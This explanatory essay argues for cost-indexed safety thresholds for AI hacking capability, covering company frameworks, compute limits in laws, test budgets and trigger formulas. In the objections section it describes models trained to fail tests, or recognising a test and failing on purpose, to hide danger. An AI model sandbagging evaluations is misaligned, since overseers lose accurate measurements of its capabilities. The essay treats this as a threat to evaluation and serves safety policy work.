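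The definition may also change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needed a broader approach than the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite in progress. OpenAI still used the same two conditions for Astra's release in September.

OpenAI has a second document for meeting its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its top level for hacking repeats the Critical definition, but the level below requires "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The lower level is closer to measuring proliferation because it specifies who gains the capability. It still doesn't set a budget, so a small organisation could be three people with $500 or a security company with millions.

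### Anthropic and Google

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for hacking. It has two for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other concerns well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Cheaper tokens would make little difference to such a team.

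Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on cost. A model can reach it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $20 billion a year would not qualify. If the price then fell to $5 billion, the same models would qualify without becoming any more capable.

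This is a working example of a cost-indexed threshold, which depends on what a success costs. But it compares the models with the payroll of a very large company, so it doesn't help estimate what a small group of attackers could afford.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar threshold, for models that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to help for "low to medium resourced actors". The hacking threshold mentions neither price nor resources. A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A fall in price could in principle count, since cheaper attacks may mean more attacks and so more expected harm, but Google gives no method for estimating expected harm from a price.

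Google also considers what other companies' models can do. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. That makes sense for a single company, but it means the safeguards required for a capability can weaken as the capability spreads.

### Compute and money in the law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for three of the first laws on advanced AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But the laws need a simple rule for which models or developers they cover, so they mainly use training compute, measured by the number of individual operations.

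| Law | Training compute | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | No separate limit | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | More duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million in training compute | Amended before taking effect |
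| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California's SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million in training compute | Vetoed in September 2024 |

A model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which developers must publish a framework, but lets them set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't require those thresholds to include a price.

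Two of these proposals also set lower cost thresholds for models derived from other models. SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned models if the additional training cost more than $10 million. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, which partly addressed the problem that distillation can reproduce a capability for a fraction of the original cost.

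When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The revenue limits have a related weakness, because a company with little revenue could release a very capable open-weight model and have fewer duties than a large company with a weaker one.

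The laws and frameworks also contain dollar figures for damage, which are separate from the cost of causing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers risks of more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and an attack can cause that much damage whether it costs $50 or $50 million to carry out.

### A developer's spending and a user's price

A limit on training costs applies when a developer spends more than a set amount, so it stops covering a capability once efficiency gains bring the training cost below that amount. Those gains also make the capability cheaper to use, and a limit on cost per success would begin to cover it once a user could pay less than a set amount per solved task.

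Suppose a dangerous capability costs $200 million to train and $5,000 per success. Suppose also that training costs fall by a factor of 14 a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's best guess plus better hardware, and that the cost per success falls by a factor of ten.

| | Today | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model with the capability | $200 million | $14 million |
| Covered by a law on training above $100 million | Yes | No |
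| Cost per success | $5,000 | $500 |
| Covered by a rule on successes below $1,000 | No | Yes |

The training law would still cover the original model, because its developer spent $200 million. But a later developer could train an equally dangerous model for $14 million, which is below the law's limit. By then, more organisations could afford to train such a model, and more people could afford to use it.

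Dollar limits on training also become outdated faster than compute limits, because cheaper hardware affects only the dollar figure. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the same run will cost about $71 million next year. Under a rule like SB 1047's, which required a model to exceed both limits, that run would no longer count.

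### Why a compute line covers less over time

Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less useful. Suppose a capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice the Californian threshold. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, a developer could train a model with that capability below the Californian threshold after about four months, and below the EU's after about 16 months. If the requirement only halves each year, the slow end of Epoch AI's interval, the developer would have to wait one year for the first and just over four years for the second.

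The number of models above the threshold can still grow during this time, because the largest developers keep spending more. Regulators' list of covered models could get longer even as more models with the original capability fall below the threshold.

Training compute also misses what happens after training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and that future agreements may need to cover inference or later training instead. SB 53 partly does this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But no training threshold counts the extra compute used when a user gives a finished model a larger token budget.

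Regulators could respond by lowering the compute thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year. But a lower threshold also covers older and less efficient models. To keep up with a tenfold yearly improvement, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^23 after three years. That would cover GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations and which had almost no ability to hack.

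Regulators could instead set the threshold in effective compute, which includes gains from algorithms. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training. This threshold only prompted new tests, so it didn't need much precision. A legal limit would need an agreed rate of algorithmic progress, and the estimates Epoch AI collected range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year.

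Capability tests measure what a model can do, so regulators don't have to guess it from compute. The EU already uses both. The Commission can consider benchmark results and the number of users when it designates a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Compute is still a convenient first filter because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Test results also depend on how much the testers spend.

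### How a test budget becomes a price limit

AISI warns that a larger token budget could change a model's risk classification, for example if its success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it succeeds 20% of the time. If the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget, this model reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would measure 17.5% and clear the model. If they spent a few dollars more per attempt, at AISI's costs, to allow 20 million, they would measure about 23% and not clear it.

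A spending cap and a required success rate together set an implicit limit on cost per success. With a cap of $10 per attempt and a required rate of 20%, a model counts as dangerous only if it costs $50 or less per success. A model that needed $200 for each attempt but always succeeded would probably seem harmless in this test, even though $200 is well within the $1,000 that Irregular thinks some attackers can afford.

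Developers base the decision on more than one score. OpenAI says it also considers expert testing and the quality of each evaluation, and it treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, as it did with Astra in August. This caution makes a misleading score less dangerous, but outsiders still need to know the budget to judge how cautious the decision was.

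### Who discloses the budgets

AISI found that some organisations report the limits they set on tests, but not consistently. Until October 2024, Anthropic's testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic then replaced these figures with a requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It explained that specific methods become outdated and that the science was too immature to set a precise buffer.

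The change made the rule more realistic, but testers who spend no more than an attacker get little advance warning from the tests themselves, so any earlier warning has to come from the estimate of future progress. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no minimum test budget. It commits the company to "significant effort" on investigating risks and requires public reports on the evaluations and their results, but has no specific rule about publishing what the evaluations cost.

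Google aims to use "appropriate" amounts of inference compute in its tests but doesn't give a figure. It says its evaluations need to be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers do. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google hasn't dealt with, Google may give governments details of how it designed the evaluations. That would help regulators but wouldn't let the public compare test budgets.

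OpenAI published part of the testing budget behind its decision on Astra. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports five attempts per vulnerability on an exploit-building benchmark and four per task on a reverse-engineering benchmark. Astra solved 99.2% of the reverse-engineering tasks at least once, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens. Readers can convert token counts like these into approximate prices.

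The budget for the expert-led tests, which were closest to the Critical definition, is much less clear because OpenAI gives no token counts or dollar costs for them. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the same job. It took 29 hours to build an attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The operating-system attack took up to 12 hours. On Zero Energy, Astra ran for a similar time at a median cost of $429, but running 64 subagents in parallel could have cost far more.

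The system card includes one cost comparison, Irregular's estimate that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. The saving would disappear if Astra's tokens cost three times as much as Sol's. OpenAI doesn't say whether the estimate includes failed attempts.

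## How a threshold indexed to cost would work

A cost-indexed threshold would require action once the price of carrying out a dangerous task with AI falls below a set amount. That amount has to be higher than attackers can afford, so that defenders have time to prepare before the price falls that far. Testers could measure how well a model performs on a fixed budget, measure the cost of reaching a fixed success rate, or plot success against spending.

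### Three designs

The simplest design fixes the budget, which METR describes as the typical way to report evaluations. Kassianik and colleagues compare security agents at several fixed cost levels instead of reporting only their best results. At least one company has a hacking threshold of this kind, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. A model reaches it if a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, spending three months and $1 million on compute, would have "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure".

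A model that needs the whole $1 million and one that needs $1,000 would both reach this threshold, so it wouldn't show a thousandfold fall in price. The budget is also 200 times the roughly $5,000 that one hacker spent on tokens to break into more than 100 companies in autumn 2026.

A threshold that fixed the success rate and measured the cost of reaching it would register the fall in cost. Irregular's cost per success is the closest published idea to a safety threshold of this kind. In one of its challenges, a model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat a challenge like this as practically solved, because many attackers could afford that amount.

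Irregular wants to tie thresholds to the resources of the relevant attackers, with a buffer in case the attackers get better results than the testers did. But it doesn't set a threshold in dollars or say how large the buffer should be. The company with the $1 million threshold also counts a model as dangerous if it makes finding unknown flaws at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. Whether a model meets that condition depends heavily on the starting price. A fall from $1 million to $100,000 would meet it, but a fall from $2,000 to $300 would not, even though the second would probably bring in more attackers.

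A full curve lets regulators look up the success rate at any budget the testers covered. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results this way because the low end shows what poorly funded attackers could do and the high end shows what well-funded ones could do. AISI plots progress through The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range, against tokens used, and ARC Prize has published GPT-6 Astra's scores and costs at six levels of effort. Gundlach and colleagues call on evaluators to publish price and resource data more widely. Any of the three designs would need that data, although the call is for disclosure rather than a threshold.

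Curves can be hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both stopped improving on The Last Ones before they reached 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the range. METR notes that an agent may plan differently if told its budget. The first 10 million tokens of a long run may therefore understate what the model could do if told to finish within 10 million. Estimates are also often least certain at the expensive end of a curve. AISI, for example, ran some older models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million.

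Nobody seems to have published a safety threshold based on a full curve, or one calculated from an attacker's budget and the time defenders need. The laws have no such threshold either, since *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of their compute thresholds imposes a duty on running a model.

### An illustrative specification

The following specification is an illustration, not a published proposal, and all its values are assumptions.

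| Part | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Breaking into 20 simulated company networks that the testers keep private |
| Required reliability | An 80% chance of at least one success per network, counting retries |
| Attacker's budget (B) | $100 per break-in |
| Time defenders need (L) | Six months |

The budget is per break-in because a hacker with $5,000 who wants a hundred victims can spend only $50 on each.

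The waiting-time formula gives the time a cost takes to fall to B. Setting that time equal to L and solving for the cost gives the price at which defenders have to start:

trigger = B × r^L

Here r is the factor by which the price falls each year, and L is in years. For an attacker's budget of $100 and a preparation time of six months, the trigger is $224 if prices fall fivefold a year, $316 if they fall tenfold and $557 if they fall 31-fold. If a break-in costs that much today, an attacker with $100 should be able to afford one in six months.

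Suppose a model costs $8 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time. An 80% chance of at least one success takes 32 attempts, or $256. At that cost, defenders who expect a fivefold fall could wait, because their trigger is $224, but those who expect a tenfold fall would have to start, because theirs is $316. The decision also depends on the required reliability, since the average cost per success is $160, which is below all three triggers.

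The same formula can improve the fixed-budget design. Testers could give a model $316 per network and check whether it succeeds on at least 80% of them. This test costs less than finding the exact price, but it doesn't show how close a failing model came to passing.

### How uncertainty about the decline widens the trigger

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of r, with their 90% intervals, give these triggers for the same budget and preparation time, rounded to the nearest $10:

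| Benchmark | Yearly factor of decline | Trigger at the estimate | Range of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | $230 | $160 to $340 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | $340 | $230 to $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 (0.68 to 32) | $220 | $80 to $570 |

Programming is the closest of the three to hacking and has the widest range. The low end of that range is below the attacker's budget of $100, because a factor below 1 means prices are rising. A trigger below the budget would be useless, since the attacker could already pay by the time the cost fell that far, so the trigger has to be at least B.

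Overestimating r is safer than underestimating it. If defenders assume a fivefold fall and set the trigger at $224, but prices fall 31-fold, they get less than three months instead of six. If they assume a 31-fold fall and prices fall only fivefold, they start at $557 and have almost 13 months. The second mistake may lead them to restrict a model or pay for repairs earlier than necessary.

The range of possible triggers widens quickly if defenders need longer to prepare. For two years of preparation, the trigger is $2,500 at a fivefold fall and about $96,000 at a 31-fold fall. A range that wide makes it hard to justify writing any one threshold into law. A long preparation time therefore requires either a much better estimate of r or a trigger that doesn't depend on it.

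Irregular's buffer for better elicitation would raise the trigger further. If attackers might solve the task for a third of what the testers pay, the trigger would rise from $316 to about $950.

### When the first price is already low

The formula depends on testers being able to watch the price fall. They couldn't do that on AISI's Zero Energy range. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the price was undefined until GPT-6 Astra succeeded at a median of $429. The median then fell to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

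At $429, the price was still above the triggers for a fivefold and a tenfold fall, but about two months later it was below both. If prices then fell tenfold a year, someone with $100 could afford a break-in after another 2.7 months, less than half the time defenders were supposed to have.

Better estimates of r wouldn't fix this, because there is no price before the first success. The problem is likely to recur, because new models tend to reach scores that, as METR notes, earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

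### A second trigger at the first success

The remedy is a second trigger that goes off when any model first completes a task, whatever the cost. If AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra when it came out, this trigger would have gone off on Zero Energy about two months before the price trigger. Together with the 2.7 months, that would have given defenders almost five months. They would have had the full six only if testers had seen an earlier model succeed at a higher price.

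That means testing with large budgets. By the rule of three, a model that fails n independent attempts probably has a success rate below about 3/n. At that rate, an 80% chance of success takes about 0.54n attempts. So if testers spend X dollars on a task without a success, an 80% chance of success probably costs at least 0.54X.

Testers would have to spend about $590 per task to rule out a price below $316, and about $18,600 to rule out a price below $10,000.

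Even $18,600 might not be enough. If each attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy cost the hypothetical $400 and had a 1% chance of success, spending that much would have given only about a 37% chance of seeing the model succeed.

Testers also have to decide how to divide the money among runs. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting 10 million tokens among ten short runs, instead of using them all in one long run, raised the success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%. Below about 5 million total tokens, the single long run did better. Hacking ranges can take much longer than these tasks, so testers should make sure each run is long enough before they pay for more runs.

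Spending more on computation can't overcome all of a model's limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many ways of using extra computation reach a plateau, so a model at GPT-4's level might gain little from 100,000 times as much. With a large budget, testers can find tasks that the current model can solve but that are expensive to run, but they can't predict what the next model will do.

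A single success should be enough to set off the safety trigger, after checking that the model didn't cheat or benefit from a fault in the setup. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as unlocked only if a model solves it in at least two of five attempts, to rule out luck. That rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but as a safety trigger it would usually miss a model with a 10% success rate, which would pass only about 8% of the time.

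The two triggers should lead to different actions. After the first success, the developer could warn the government, give defenders early access to the model, and start monthly price tests. The price trigger would set the deadline for starting the main work of repairing systems. If the first success cost $1 million and prices fell tenfold a year, an attacker with $100 would have to wait four years, so the developer might not need to restrict the model immediately. If the first success cost $429, both kinds of action would have to begin almost at once.

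The first-success trigger would still have something to watch, such as the unsolved "Elite" challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test.

### Objections and replies

**Developers control their prices.** Suppose a model uses 20 million tokens per success. At $10 per million tokens, a success costs $200, which is below all three triggers. If the developer raised the price to $30, a success with the same model would cost $600, which is above all three. A developer could also sell at a loss and make a capability look permanently cheap when it isn't.

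Reporting token counts alongside dollars, as Irregular suggests, would make price changes easy to spot. Regulators could then use the lower of the list price and the cost of running the model. A subsidised price should count because attackers pay it while it lasts. A high list price shouldn't exempt the developer, because a rival or an open-weight model may soon offer the same ability near cost. Only the developer of a closed model knows its running cost. Regulators would have to require the developer to disclose it, or else estimate it from the prices of open-weight models of similar size, which competition should keep close to the running cost.

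**Developers can train to the test.** They do this on ordinary benchmarks to look better, and under a safety threshold such tuning causes a false alarm. A threshold also gives developers an incentive to look worse. A developer might train its model to fail or waste tokens on tasks that resemble the test, which hides a real danger.

Private tasks make both harder. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes challenges that the company keeps private and designs not to overlap with public ones. Testers would also have to replace tasks over time, which is slow, since Zero Energy took five months to build. They can't compare prices from before and after a replacement unless they run the old and new tasks on the same models for at least one round. Even with private tasks, a model might recognise that it is being tested and fail deliberately. Testers could check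 its results against what real attacks cost to carry out, but only after some attacks had happened.

**Attackers' budgets are poorly known.** Company thresholds usually describe attackers by skill rather than money. Amazon's, for example, refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking (quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). Zhang argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or poorly supported. He proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including financial capacity and time horizon, and writing the description down before testing starts, as medical researchers do with trial plans.

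This makes the guess explicit, but it may still be wrong. Regulators could avoid depending on one figure by publishing triggers for several budgets. At a tenfold yearly fall and six months' notice, budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000 give triggers of $316, $3,162 and $31,623. Defenders of ordinary websites might use the $316 trigger, and power grid operators the $31,623 one. It is better to guess high, because if the true budget is ten times the assumed one, the warning comes a year late at this rate, which is longer than the six months allowed for preparation.

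**Price alone does not determine how dangerous a task is.** Writing a convincing fake email may cost almost nothing and do limited damage, while a state could cause a catastrophe with an attack that costs $10 million. Regulators can deal with the first case by including on the threshold's list only tasks that would cause serious harm if many people could do them.

The second case is a real limit because the price trigger measures how many actors could afford an attack, not how much harm the richest could do. A threshold based on ability alone, such as OpenAI's Critical level, suits that case better. The first-success trigger helps because it ignores price, but only if testers choose tasks that would matter to a state and spend enough to see them completed. A cost-indexed threshold should therefore supplement ability thresholds, not replace them.

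**A threshold on one developer doesn't bind the others.** If a US company restricts its model, a company elsewhere can still publish the weights of one that is almost as capable. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. If defenders start when a closed model first succeeds and need six months, an open-weight model could arrive anywhere from two months before they finish to one month after.

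This objection is strong against using the threshold only to restrict models, but weaker against using it as a warning, because defenders can repair their systems whether or not foreign developers agree to the rule. The same trigger could help a developer decide whether to publish a model's parameters. Zhang notes that such a release is irreversible, so the developer would have to run the tests first and leave a larger buffer for the improvements that users will make later. A government can require this of its own companies, but a developer in another country would have to accept it voluntarily or under an international agreement.

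### Who would measure, how often and at what cost

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI are the most obvious choice. AISI has already tested models before release with their safeguards off, and it doesn't sell access to models or security products. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Secrecy would help keep the tasks out of training data, but the agencies would have to publish at least the prices for companies and local governments to act on them.

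Developers could supply token counts and their own test results, and Irregular notes that some have started to do so. The document published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives an average cost per attempt on one hacking benchmark, and an update to GPT-5.2's document gives an average cost per success on Irregular's challenges. Academic groups are less likely to do this testing. Gundlach and colleagues say that it is becoming prohibitively expensive for academics, and that the private firms replacing them share only some of their data.

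Each leading model would need to be tested before release, and again afterwards as prices and the surrounding software change. Testing can take only a few days. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched the model. But AISI didn't publish its results until 1 December, after the launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports that some testers are getting far less time with models before release.

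Less frequent testing requires a higher trigger. If testers check prices every three months, a price could fall below the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. L therefore has to be nine months to guarantee six months of preparation. The triggers then rise to $334 for a fivefold fall, $562 for a tenfold fall and about $1,300 for a 31-fold fall.

With the $562 trigger, testers would spend up to about $1,050 on each task to rule out a lower price. Testing one model on 20 tasks would cost $21,000, and testing five models every three months would cost about $420,000 a year. Searching for first successes on the five hardest tasks, at $18,600 per task, would add $93,000 per new frontier model, or $558,000 a year for six models. The total would be just under $1 million a year in tokens. It would be lower if testers stopped work on a task once they had their answer, and higher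 if it included staff and the cost of building new ranges.

AISI suggests that testers may be able to save money by estimating the results of long runs from shorter ones. This could work for tasks that a model sometimes solves, because testers can extend the curve from the short runs' results. It would help little in finding first successes, because the short runs contain only failures.

Irregular argues that spending on evaluation should be proportional to the damage that misuse could cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the low end, $1 million of testing would pay for itself if the resulting warnings prevented 0.001% of the damage. Skilled staff and early access to models are probably harder to obtain than money for tokens.
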